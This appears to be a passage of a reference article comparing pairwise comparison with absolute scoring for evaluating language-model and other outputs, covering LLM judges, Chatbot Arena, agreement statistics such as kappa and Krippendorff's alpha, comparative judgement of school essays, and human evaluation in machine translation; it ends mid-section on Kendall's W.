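# Pairwise evaluation of model outputs by human annotators and automated judges

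## What pairwise evaluation is

In pairwise evaluation, two language models or other generative systems receive the same input, and a person or a program decides which output is better. The alternative is to score each output separately. Developers use pairwise evaluation to choose between two versions of an application, to rank models from different companies and to collect training data. Software makers also promote it as the more dependable method. LangChain, for example, describes pairwise scoring as a way to "generate more reliable feedback" in the reference documentation for LangSmith, its tool for testing applications built on language models. Whether the feedback is more reliable depends on the judge, the question asked and what "reliable" means.

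Pairwise evaluation suits tasks that have no single correct answer. A program can check an arithmetic problem against an answer key, but there is no key for a summary of a scientific paper or a reply to an angry customer, because many different texts would do and it is hard to write rules for what makes one better than another. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Chatbot Arena* that a definitive answer is "sometimes unattainable" for many complex tasks. Pairwise comparison is less attractive where a good metric exists. In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) compared overall scores with pairwise comparisons on synthetic and real data and found that overall scores gave more reliable rankings. Pairwise comparisons were better at identifying strong models that the overall scores had underrated, especially in tasks such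 as text generation, where quality is hard to define.

Pairwise comparison is much older than language models. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a method for deriving a scale from judgements of pairs, which he applied to weights, handwriting specimens and, later, opinions about capital punishment. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented a model that estimates each competitor's strength from a record of wins and losses. Developers of language models later used pairwise comparison for training, in a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two responses, and the developers train a second model to predict those choices and use its predictions as a reward. Public model arenas followed, including Chatbot Arena, a free website that opened in April 2023. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two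 anonymous models and learns which models they were only after voting. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that users of the site, now called Arena, had submitted more than 10 million comparisons by June 2026. Other researchers have used pairwise comparison to evaluate code completion, answers to questions about scientific literature and, in *DSArena* (2026), complete data-science reports.

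### Scoring alone and judging together

A pairwise comparison is a single judgement of which of two outputs for the same input is better, made after seeing both. Absolute scoring, or pointwise scoring, means scoring an output without seeing another one for comparison. A person who does either task is an annotator, and a large language model that does either under written instructions is an LLM judge. A pairwise evaluator is any program that takes two outputs and returns a decision, whether it calls an LLM judge or applies a fixed rule such as "choose the shorter output".

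*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses both a scoring prompt and a pairwise prompt for LLM judges. With the scoring prompt, the judge sees one response and rates it with a whole number from 0 to 100, considering helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. With the pairwise prompt, the judge sees two responses to the same question and says which is better, with a tie allowed only when they are "truly indistinguishable". The judge needs some idea of what a 70 looks like to score a response, but not to compare two.

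In pairwise evaluation, an evaluator sees two outputs together and judges them as a pair. People often confuse this with scoring each output alone and subtracting one score from the other, which also ends with a statement that A beat B. *Pairwise Evaluations with LangSmith* (2024), the post in which LangChain announced its pairwise feature, distinguishes the two. In the company's older comparison view, a user would grade each output separately, say from 1 to 10, and then look for cases where one had the higher grade. In the pairwise feature, the evaluator receives both outputs at once and compares them directly.

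*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey of models that grade the answers of other models, defines a pointwise model as a function of a prompt and one response, R(p, a) = r, where r is a number. A pairwise model, R(p, a, b), takes a prompt and two responses and returns the preferred one. A pointwise score for a cannot depend on b, because b is not an input. In a pairwise comparison, b can change what the judge notices in a. This may help, if b states a fact that a left out, or hurt, if b merely makes a look dull. Three pairwise decisions can also form a circle, with a preferred to b, b to c, and c to a. Separate scores cannot form a circle, because if a scores above b and b above c, a must score above c.

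Scoring outputs separately and comparing them directly give different results in practice. *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of models that evaluate speech, turned separate scores into preferences and found that even the best scoring set-up chose correctly only 55–59% of the time, while direct comparison reached 65–70%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the scores had lost most of the information that the same kind of judge could extract from a pair.

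In an intermediate arrangement, the judge sees both responses but scores each one. *MENLO* (2025), which studies how native-like a model's writing is in 47 languages, tested this with a rubric. The judge's preferences were up to 18 percentage points more accurate than those of a judge that saw one response at a time. Both judges gave scores, so the gain came from seeing the other response. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports the opposite tendency for models that the researchers only prompted. When these models placed texts on a scale for traits such as grandstanding, scoring texts one at a time tended to work better and took less computation. Comparing pairs did help once the researchers trained the models for the task.

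### Ten papers, four models and too many perfect scores

An example from LangChain's post shows why comparing outputs is attractive. LangChain asked four language models to write an engaging tweet summarising each of ten academic papers. An LLM judge then graded every tweet from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on five criteria, including the use of emojis and an engaging title. Three of the four models received a perfect score, so the scores could not rank those three.

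A rating scale cannot distinguish between outputs that all get the top score. LangChain therefore wrote a second evaluator with similar criteria, gave it two tweets about the same paper, and asked which was more engaging. This time the results showed clear preferences for some models over others.

The comparison distinguished between three models with identical marks, which is useful to a developer who has to pick one. But its preferences may not have been correct. LangChain reported no win counts and did not check the verdicts against human readers. With only ten papers, a lopsided result can also come from luck. If the judge had chosen at random for each paper, one of the two models being compared would still have won at least eight of the ten comparisons about 11% of the time. Scoring might also have separated the three models if it had used a stricter rubric or a scale with more room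 at the top.

Pairwise comparison can detect differences that should not count. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested speech judges on recordings of synthetic speech and copies that differed only in volume. One judge, SQ-LLM, gave the original and the louder copy identical scores when it heard them separately, but favoured the louder copy when it heard them as a pair. All five judges that could compare pairs favoured the copy when it was 6 decibels louder, with an average preference of 0.578, where 0.5 would mean no preference. The louder speech was no better, so SQ-LLM's identical separate scores were correct.

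### Verdicts, ties and win rates

Each comparison produces one of three verdicts: the first output is better, the second is better, or they tie. Software usually stores the verdict as numbers. In the sample code of LangChain's *How to run a pairwise evaluation*, the LLM judge returns 1 if the first answer is better, 2 if the second is better and 0 for a tie. The program then converts this into a score for each output: 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0 and 0. Unlike absolute scores, these depend on which outputs were compared. A 1 means that an output was judged better than one particular alternative on one particular input, and the same output might have received a 0 against a stronger one.

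A win rate is the share of comparisons that one system wins. Anyone reporting it needs to name the opponent and state how ties are counted. A system with 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties has a win rate of 50% if ties count as zero wins and 60% if each counts as half a win. Many evaluations judge every candidate against the same baseline, which is a fixed system or set of answers, so that the candidates' win rates are comparable.

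Verdicts and win rates don't show whether the outputs were any good, because one of two useless answers can still win by being slightly better. Chatbot Arena addressed this by adding a fourth button, "both are bad", to the buttons for the two models and a tie, which lets voters make an absolute judgement in a pairwise interface. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe the voter's decision with two perceived qualities, q_a and q_b, and a threshold r, the lowest quality the voter will accept. If both qualities are below r, the voter rejects both answers. Otherwise the better answer wins. For example, if a voter rates the answers 6 and 4, the first wins when the threshold is 5. When the threshold is 7, the voter presses "both are bad" despite still preferring the first answer.

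Chen and colleagues used this distinction to study about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed in that time. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and they conclude that the voters' standards had risen. Among votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, the period with the most data, so voters' preferences between the same two models held steady. Their model of voting does not guarantee this, because a higher threshold also changes which comparisons end with a winner, so the result may not hold for other voters or models.

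### Reliability and validity

The claim that comparing outputs is better than scoring them can mean that comparison is more reliable or that it is more valid. A judgement is reliable if the same annotator or LLM judge gives the same answer when repeating it, or if another annotator gives that answer too. It is valid if it correctly answers the question the evaluator meant to ask. An annotator or judge that always picks the longer text is perfectly reliable, but close to worthless if the question was which text is more accurate.

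Inconsistency between annotators limits how accurate they can be on average. Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs, each with a right answer, and disagree on 30. At least one of them is wrong on each of those 30 pairs, so at least 30 of their 200 verdicts are wrong and their average accuracy is at most 85%. Their agreement on the other 70 pairs does not show that those verdicts are right, because both may have made the same mistake.

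Validity is harder to measure because these tasks have no answer key. Whose verdicts make a good check depends largely on the criterion. The verdicts of a fair sample of users come close to settling which reply users like better, but doctors' verdicts would be a better guide than popularity to which reply gives sounder medical advice. Agreement with humans can mislead even on simple matters. When Huo and colleagues played their recordings to people, the listeners also favoured the louder copy, at a rate of 0.612. Checking the judges against those listeners would have made the judges' preference seem valid, although the extra volume had not improved the speech.

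### Agreement beyond chance

Most studies measure reliability as inter-annotator agreement, which is how often annotators give the same verdict. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people who never read the outputs would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two annotators, corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce, and divides by the largest improvement on chance that was possible:

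kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Suppose two annotators agree on 70 of 100 pairs, with no ties, and each picks the first output half the time. By chance, they would both pick the first output on 25 pairs and both pick the second on another 25, for a total of 50 agreements. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, which means their agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means they agreed less often than chance.

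The chance term depends on how the verdicts are split between the two outputs. If both annotators pick the first output 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.68 (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2), and the same 70 agreements yield a kappa of only 0.06. Kappa may be this low because two careless annotators kept choosing whichever output came first, or because one system, always shown first, really was much better, which left little room for agreement above chance. Any kappa is therefore best reported with the raw agreement and the split of the verdicts.

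Correcting for chance agreement matters a good deal when comparing scoring with pairwise choice. Two annotators who use all five points of a scale equally often will give the same score 20% of the time by chance, whereas chance agreement on a choice between two outputs is 50%. If annotators agree exactly on 50% of scores and on 70% of pairs, the raw percentages suggest a large advantage for pairwise comparison, but the kappas are nearly the same, at 0.375 and 0.40.

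Even this counts a 4 against a 5 as just as large a disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha serves the same purpose as kappa but can weight disagreements by their size. It also works with any number of annotators, even when each has judged only some of the items, as is common. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 again means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80. The two annotators who agreed on 70 of 100 pairs would fall far short of both thresholds. But the convention comes from work in which trained readers sort texts by a shared set of rules, and it may be too strict for matters of preference, where two careful people can disagree without either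 being wrong.

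## The argument that comparing is more reliable than scoring

The case for comparison comes mainly from psychology and from school examinations. Examiners call the method comparative judgement: they repeatedly choose the better of two pieces of work, and a statistical model turns their choices into a score for each piece. The argument has five premises:

1. Annotators use a rating scale differently from one another, and each annotator drifts over time.
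2. A comparison cancels the annotator's personal standard.
3. Rating scales are coarse, so outputs of different quality get equal scores.
4. Small differences show only when both outputs are in view.
5. Choosing is easier and quicker than grading.

There is some truth in all five, but several of them count against careless scoring more than against scoring as such.

### Lenient and severe annotators

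People who rate things on a scale interpret its numbers in different ways, which is the usual reason for distrusting their scores, as Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, explain. A simple model describes the problem:

score = quality + annotator's offset + noise

The offset is the annotator's habitual leniency or severity. The noise is anything else that changes a score on one occasion, such as the annotator skipping a line or getting distracted.

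Suppose output A has a quality of 3.0 and output B a quality of 3.4. A lenient annotator, who scores everything one point too high, scores A, and a neutral annotator scores B. Ignoring noise, A gets 4.0 and B gets 3.4, so A wins although B is better. If either annotator had compared the two, B would have won. The lenient annotator would have seen them as a 4.0 and a 4.4, because the offset raises both equally and doesn't change the difference between them. Comparison also removes the effect of some annotators spreading their scores more widely than others, because stretching a scale doesn't change the order.

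An obvious objection is that this error arises because the evaluator gave the two outputs to different people. If each annotator scores both outputs, the offset cancels in scoring too. If annotators don't have time to score everything, the evaluator can estimate each annotator's leniency from their average score and subtract it, as long as all annotators received outputs of similar overall quality. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, tried a version of this on school essays. Comparisons of random pairs predicted pupils' results in other English assessments better than a single examiner's raw marks did, but almost half of that advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted every examiner's marks to the same average and spread.

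Drift makes the correction harder. An annotator who is lenient in the morning and neutral in the afternoon could give A a 4.0 before lunch and B a 3.4 after it, and subtracting that person's average for the day from both scores would leave the gap unchanged. A comparison avoids this because the annotator judges both outputs at the same time. Scoring the two outputs back to back would also avoid most of it.

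An experiment in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) offers a better reply to the objection. The researchers recruited 100 people for each of seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Some people estimated a number for each item, such as the share of a box that a circle filled. Others saw the items in pairs and chose the one for which they thought the number was larger. The researchers then turned each person's estimates into an order, which removed any consistent tendency to guess high or low. Direct comparison still had the lower error on all seven tasks. For circles the error was 6%, against 18% for the converted scores, and for distances between cities it was 17% against 46%.

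Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare two things by silently scoring each and picking the higher score. If they did, asking for the comparison directly should not have helped. The results are weaker for rating product taglines, the task closest to judging generated text, where the figures were 29% and 31%. Those figures measure disagreement between people, since taglines have no right answer. The study also counted equal scores as half an error, so ties may account for part of the gap on every task.

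Annotators can value different things whether they compare outputs or score them. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022) describes a study in which pupils and teachers compared reports of a chemistry experiment. Each group produced a highly reliable ranking, with reliabilities of 0.893 and 0.874, although the pupils prioritized factual recall and the teachers prioritized scientific explanation.

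### Thurstone's model

L. L. Thurstone's model of comparison brings the noise back in. In its simplest case, the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((qA − qB) / (σ√2))

Here qA and qB are the qualities of the two outputs, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise in the annotator's impression of a single output, or roughly how far that impression typically is from the true quality. A comparison involves two noisy impressions whose variances add up to 2σ², so the standard deviation of the difference is σ√2. Φ (phi) is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5, an even chance, and Φ(1) is about 0.84. The annotator's offset does not appear because it has already cancelled.

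With qualities of 3.0 and 3.4 and a σ of 0.5, an annotator comparing the outputs prefers B about 71% of the time. If the lenient annotator scores A and the neutral one scores B, B gets the higher score only about 20% of the time. But if one annotator scores both outputs on a scale without rounding, B gets the higher score 71% of the time, the same as in a direct comparison. Under this model, then, comparison has no advantage over two scores from the same person. It does better only if seeing both outputs reduces the noise or makes the two errors more alike, so that they partly cancel, and only experiments can show whether this happens. The general version of Thurstone's model allows for such correlated errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the noise in the difference falls from 0.71 to 0.50, and the annotator prefers B about 79% of the time.

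Thurstone's simplest case also assumes that every output is equally hard to judge and that the errors are independent. Kelly and colleagues point out that it makes more assumptions than any of his other cases, and that Thurstone recommended it for "rather coarse scaling". He also doubted that the method suited very dissimilar items. This doubt matters for open-ended questions, where one answer may be two blunt sentences and the other a page of qualifications.

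### Coarse scales

If response A merits a 3.0 and response B a 3.4, an evaluator scoring in whole numbers gives both a 3, and they tie. A direct comparison can still favour B. LangChain's tweet-writing test had the same problem at the top of the scale, where three models received perfect scores.

One remedy is a finer scale. With half points, the two outputs would get 3.0 and 3.5. Another is to average several annotators' scores, because noise then helps recover the difference lost to rounding. If the noise has a σ of 0.5, about 41% of neutral annotators would give B a 4, and the average of many whole-number scores would be very close to 3.4.

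Examiners have had good results with a coarse scale. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) asked examiners to place English essays in broad levels without choosing an exact mark within a level. The levels ran from 0 to 6 for content and organisation and from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy. The reliability of one such quick mark was 0.63, and the reliability of the average of three was 0.84.

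A defender of comparison could answer that a finer scale requires distinctions people cannot make, but the same limit applies to comparisons. Kelly and colleagues cite research suggesting that an individual examiner probably can't separate pieces of work that are only a few marks apart. Likewise, an annotator who must choose between two nearly equal outputs may guess, and the statistical model will still give every output its own score. Kinnear and colleagues list these unique scores, each with a standard error, as a feature of comparative judgement. The standard errors are needed to tell a real difference from an accidental one. A single comparison also discards the size of the difference, so B's win over A looks the same whether B's quality is 3.4 or 5.0.

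### Seeing both outputs

The psychologist Donald Laming wrote that "all judgments are comparisons of one thing with another". On this view, an annotator who scores an output alone is comparing it with remembered or imagined examples, and a second output provides something definite to compare it with. Advocates of comparative judgement often quote him, but Kelly and colleagues object that they rarely quote his further claim that these judgements are "little better than ordinal", meaning that people can put things in order but can say little about how far apart they are. Laming thought people were better at comparing than at absolute judgement, but not good at either. He used his research to argue that examinations should contain only questions that examiners can mark objectively.

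Long texts are also harder to compare. Thurstone's subjects compared handwriting samples and short statements, which they could take in almost at once. An annotator comparing two essays has to remember the first while reading the second. Tom Bramley, a researcher on examinations, suggested that judges in this position might instead judge each text against an internal standard, which comparison should make unnecessary.

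Benton and Gallacher tested whether seeing two essays side by side made any difference to how well examiners judged them. One group of examiners had compared random pairs from 150 essays of about 500 words by 16-year-olds, and a separate group of 17 had marked every essay out of 40. For each real comparison, the researchers took the marks that one member of the second group had given the same two essays. They treated the essay with the higher mark as the winner and chose at random if the marks were equal. These rebuilt comparisons predicted the pupils' results in other English assessments about as well as the real ones did. The researchers concluded that placing two essays next to each other has no special benefit.

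This is the strongest evidence against the idea that people judge better when they can see both outputs, although it comes from one task and examiners who were used to marking. A 40-mark scale also produces fewer ties than a five-point one. The result is compatible with the advantage that Shah and colleagues found for circles, because a person can take in two circles at a glance. Neither study used language model outputs, but other researchers have measured agreement on those directly. Seeing a rival output can also draw attention to something irrelevant, such as a more confident tone.

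### The time it takes

Comparing is quicker than careful marking. In the essay study, a comparison took 3.5 minutes on average, while marking one essay took roughly 7. Since each comparison covers two essays, the examiners judged essays about four times as fast by comparing them. In the experiments of Shah and colleagues, the median person took 144 seconds to compare paragraphs by their number of spelling mistakes, and 525 seconds to count the mistakes in each.

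Most of the remaining time goes on reading. Benton and Gallacher calculated that their examiners read about 300 words a minute, close to a good reader's normal speed on a screen. They doubted a report that examiners could compare English essays in 23 seconds, because that would mean reading almost 3,000 words a minute if the essays were as long as those in their own study. A pairwise interface therefore cannot save much time on long outputs unless annotators skim.

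A comparison also yields less information than a score. It has two possible results if ties are excluded, whereas a score from 1 to 100 has a hundred, so evaluators need more comparisons to reach the same precision. Shah and colleagues found that comparing can still be worthwhile if it is accurate enough. They combined the answers of five people at a time to estimate the true values. For distances between cities, where comparing had been far more accurate, estimates from comparisons had about half the squared error of those from scores. For spelling mistakes, where the two methods had been closer in accuracy, scores gave very slightly lower squared error, but comparisons gave the better rank order. They advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing one.

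In schools, comparing essays has saved no time over marking them, because each essay needs so many comparisons. The examiners in the 2018 study spent more than 20 minutes on each essay over roughly 13 comparisons, about as long as three examiners would need to mark it. The resulting scores predicted other results only about as well as the average of two examiners' marks. Walland and Benton found much the same with quicker marking. They used a different set of 150 essays for each method and timed the examiners.

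| Method | Judgements per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with marks for a similar essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Pairwise comparison | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Pairwise comparison | 16 | 487 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Quick mark by level | 1 | 52 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Quick mark by level | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Full mark scheme | 1 | 149 | not measured | 0.60–0.64 |

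Giving each essay three quick marks took about a third as long as making 16 comparisons per essay. Walland and Benton calculated reliability differently for the two methods, so the matching figures of 0.84 are not strictly equivalent. The correlations in the last column can be compared, and those for comparisons and quick marks did not differ significantly. The hours exclude training and supervision, which might take less time for comparison because it needs no detailed mark scheme.

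### The reliability claimed in schools

Alastair Pollitt, who introduced comparative judgement to school assessment in England, proposed that it should replace marking. Much of its appeal was its reported reliability. In an overview of 16 exercises held between 1998 and 2015, reliability ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, which is higher than examiners usually achieve when marking essays with a scoring guide.

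These figures are usually for scale separation reliability, the share of the variation in the final scores that is real and not random error:

reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores

If the scores have a variance of 4 and the average squared standard error is 1, the reliability is (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75. The formula overestimates reliability if something spreads the scores apart without making them more accurate.

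Adaptive pairing inflates reliability estimates. In adaptive comparative judgement, which Pollitt championed, software uses the results so far to pair pieces of work that seem close in quality. This is meant to save effort, since comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one provides almost no information. But early results are partly luck. An average essay that wins its first few comparisons is then paired with other early winners. It may win only half of these later comparisons, but its score stays high because the model rates its opponents as strong. Unlucky essays' scores stay low in the same way. This spreads the scores out, and the reliability formula counts the extra spread as real differences in quality.

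Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a reliability above 0.8 from random data, in which there is no quality to measure. Adaptive pairing seems to inflate reliability with real examiners too. For the 150 English essays, adaptive comparisons had a reported reliability of 0.97 and random comparisons only 0.72, but the random comparisons predicted the pupils' other results better. Among the datasets that Kinnear and colleagues collected, adaptive exercises had an average reliability of 0.92, against 0.85 for non-adaptive exercises with a similar range of comparisons per item. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that the company Digital Assess made its pairing less adaptive because of such concerns. It also found that the usual statistical corrections do not remove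 the bias.

### Many judgements or better ones

Pairing at random avoids this inflation, but even then a reliability figure describes the finished ranking and not the single judgements behind it. Random errors tend to cancel as judgements accumulate, so a ranking can be reliable although each judgement is poor. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough idea of the effect. If one judgement has reliability r, the combination of n judgements has reliability

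nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

To test whether comparing is better than scoring, an evaluator has to give both methods the same number of judgements or, more usefully, the same amount of annotators' time. Suppose a single score has a reliability of 0.60 and a single comparison 0.20. Fifteen comparisons together would reach 0.79, which is higher than one score but lower than the 0.82 reached by averaging three scores.

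School studies have often compared the two methods on unequal numbers of judgements, because one examiner normally marks each essay while comparative judgement collects ten or more verdicts on it. Benton and Gallacher therefore attribute the success of comparative judgement to the number of judgements and to the "fancy statistics" that combine them. *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics* reanalysed published studies using raw scores in place of the statistical model, and found that reliability and validity suffered in only about a fifth of cases. The statistics may therefore matter less than Benton and Gallacher suggest, which leaves the number of judgements as a likely explanation.

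A more direct check is to split the judges at random into two groups, build a ranking from each group's judgements and see how closely the rankings agree. Across the 101 datasets of Kinnear and colleagues, the median correlation between the two rankings was 0.79, compared with a median scale separation reliability of 0.91. The split understates reliability somewhat, since each ranking uses only half the data. Collecting more judgements does not always produce a reliable ranking. In three exercises where consumers compared coffees, ice creams or pizzas, reliability stayed below 0.8 despite more than 100 comparisons per product, perhaps because people like different things.

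Some advocates have also claimed that comparative judgement is valid almost by definition. Pollitt asked what could be more valid than judging one piece of work to be more creative than another, and saw agreement among many judges as the best available evidence. Kelly and colleagues reply that this depends on who the judges are and what they look for. Jones and Inglis, who use the method themselves, agree in *The validity of comparative judgement* (2023) that its validity needs testing, and they report mostly encouraging tests from their own group. One of these also shows why testing is needed, because when judges compared primary pupils' mathematics work, writing skills as well as numeracy helped to predict the results.

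### The missing absolute level

In Thurstone's formula, a win rate depends only on the difference between the two outputs' qualities, so it cannot show whether either output is good enough. Outputs with qualities of 3.0 and 3.4 produce the same pattern of verdicts as outputs with qualities of 1.0 and 1.4, however many comparisons the evaluator collects. When Shah and colleagues estimate qualities from comparisons, they have to set the overall level by convention, which they do by making the qualities add up to zero. The subtraction that cancels the annotator's offset also removes this level, because it removes anything the two outputs have in common.

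An examination board setting a pass mark, or a developer deciding whether a medical chatbot is safe to release, could include reference outputs that experts have already judged just acceptable and see which other outputs beat them. The experts would still have to make an absolute judgement, but only about the reference outputs. Results are also hard to explain when judges compare outputs without a scoring guide. Kelly and colleagues give the example of a school-leaver who feels unfairly denied a university place and is unlikely to be satisfied to hear that experts preferred other people's work.

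## What studies of human annotators show

The school experiments used essays by pupils. To find out whether comparison also helps people judge machine-written text, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, asked professional translators to evaluate news articles that competing systems had translated from Chinese into English and from English into German. The translators worked in three ways:

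- They marked the errors in one translation at a time, giving each error a type and a severity. A major error usually cost five points and a minor one usually cost one.
- They marked errors in the same way, but with two translations of the same text side by side.
- They read two translations side by side and said which was better or much better, or that the two were about the same, without marking errors.

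The same three translators judged each translation under all three methods, so differences between people cannot explain the results. Song and colleagues turned the error marks into verdicts by picking the translation that had lost fewer points as the winner. They then calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each method's verdicts.

| Method | Alpha, Chinese–English | Alpha, English–German | Relative time per translation |
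|---|---|---|---|
| Marking errors separately | 0.218 | 0.235 | 1 |
| Marking errors side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 | about 1.2 |
| Choosing the better translation | 0.238 | 0.240 | about 0.4 |

Simply choosing between outputs raised agreement by only 0.02 in one language pair and by less than 0.01 in the other. The one large gain came from marking errors side by side in German. Song and colleagues conclude that comparison improves agreement, but acknowledge that neither side-by-side method raised it significantly among these experts. All six agreement values are far below the usual minimum of 0.667, partly because the researchers deliberately paired systems of similar quality, which are the hardest to tell apart.

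### Shared errors and long passages

The main benefit of marking errors side by side was consistency. When two translations contained the same error and the translators saw only one translation at a time, they marked it identically in only 24% of cases for Chinese–English and 40% for English–German. When they saw both together, they did so in 67% and 78% of cases. Catching an error in one translation but missing it in the other makes two equally good translations look different. This would explain why separate marking produced ties on only about 7% of passages, while the side-by-side methods produced them on 12–19%.

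Consistency also rose for translations that the translators had not seen side by side, from 24% to 45% and from 42% to 61%. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations had sharpened the translators' standards. But the translators marked translations separately in 2023 and side by side in 2024, so they may have improved through practice. The gap in time could also explain some of the improvement in agreement.

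Song and colleagues suggest that choosing produced less agreement than marking errors side by side because a translator who only chooses has to weigh accuracy, grammar and style all at once, without a written list of errors to settle the matter. This should be harder with long passages, and the results partly support this. On the shortest third of passages, which averaged 11 to 13 words, choosing had an alpha of about 0.30 in both language pairs, against roughly 0.20 for separate marking. On the longest third, choosing had no real advantage in Chinese–English and had a lower alpha than separate marking in English–German, at 0.165 against 0.231. The longest English–German passages averaged 129 words, which is still shorter than many chatbot answers. Each English–German group contained only about 35 passages, so the exact figures are uncertain.

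Translators also marked more major accuracy errors when they saw two translations side by side. In Chinese–English, they marked 3,027, compared with 2,120 when they marked each translation separately. They had previously labeled some of these as style or terminology errors. But when the researchers reviewed 50 passages from one system, they found many accuracy errors that the translators had not marked at all the first time.

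The three methods gave the same winner for all five pairs of Chinese–English systems and for four of the five English–German pairs. In the remaining pair, choosing reversed the order, but by a margin small enough to be due to chance.

Plain choosing looks much better once time is taken into account, because a translator can make two and a half choices in the time it takes to mark the same two translations separately. If alpha is treated as the reliability of a single judgement, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough estimate of the reliability each method would reach if the evaluator used the same total hours but added translators. For English–German, it would be 0.44 for choosing, 0.32 for side-by-side marking and 0.23 for separate marking. For Chinese–English, it would be 0.44 for choosing and 0.22 for both kinds of marking. Choosing is therefore the better method for an evaluator who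 only wants to know which of two systems is better, but fixing the systems requires the list of errors that marking produces.

### Why translation contests gave up ranking

This saving applies to two systems. With ten systems, a translator who marks ten translations of a text separately produces verdicts for all 45 pairs. Comparing all 45 pairs directly would take about 3.6 times as long. Evaluators can skip some pairs and estimate the missing results, but the number of pairs still grows roughly with the square of the number of systems. This problem helped end the use of comparisons in WMT, the main annual contest for machine translation.

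WMT began with absolute scoring. In 2006 its annotators scored each translation from 1 to 5 for fluency and for how much of the meaning it kept. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) traces this scale to American government evaluations in the 1990s and criticises its vague definitions, such as "much meaning" for a meaning score of 3. The contest then moved to relative ranking, in which annotators ranked up to five translations of a sentence. According to *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), ranking produced better agreement than the old scale, both between annotators and when one annotator repeated the task.

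Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012) reported that annotators did not agree particularly well even when simply asked whether translation A was better than translation B. Annotators who saw the same pair twice also often disagreed with their own earlier verdict. Differences in taste or leniency between annotators cannot explain this inconsistency, because both verdicts came from the same person.

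In 2016 the organisers tried out direct assessment, in which an annotator uses a slider to score one translation at a time from 0 to 100. It became the contest's main method the following year. The organisers' presentation *Direct Assessment* (2016) estimated that ranking took about eight hours of work per system and direct assessment about two and a half. Direct assessment also let the organisers hire crowdworkers for translations into English, because annotators compared each translation with a human one and did not need to know the original language. The change seemed to do little harm, since the two methods' results for the competing systems correlated at 0.92 to 0.997 across seven language pairs.

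*On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that scores were more consistent than the rankings, which often contradicted one another, and that average scores could be compared across translations. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) reports that the organisers also published results standardised for each annotator, to correct for lenient and severe annotators.

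Song and colleagues note that direct assessment needs 15 or more judgements per item to be reliable, and that as systems improved, it mistakenly rated very good human translations below machine output. In 2021 WMT introduced expert error marking, which Song and colleagues later used as their point of comparison. The contest's history therefore gives mixed support to pairwise evaluation. Ranking improved on a vague five-point scale, but the organisers abandoned it when they had a finer scale and enough annotators to average out the noise.

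### Fifteen experts and 150 paintings

The clearest gain in agreement from simply choosing between two items comes from a study of images. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, recruited 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting and divided them into three panels of five. Each panel judged 50 paintings of one kind: flowers and birds, landscapes or figures. The experts first rated each painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities.

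Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured how well the rankings agreed with Kendall's W. The calculation adds up the ranks that each painting received and checks how far these totals spread out. If the experts agree, some paintings collect mostly high ranks and others mostly low ones. If they do not, the totals are all similar. For m experts and n paintings,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

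where S is the sum of the squared differences between each painting's total and the average total. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if all the totals are equal. Suppose three experts rank three paintings, and two of them give the order 1, 2, 3 while the third swaps the last two paintings. The totals are 3, 7 and 8, with an average of 6, so S is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14 and W is 168/216, or 0.78.

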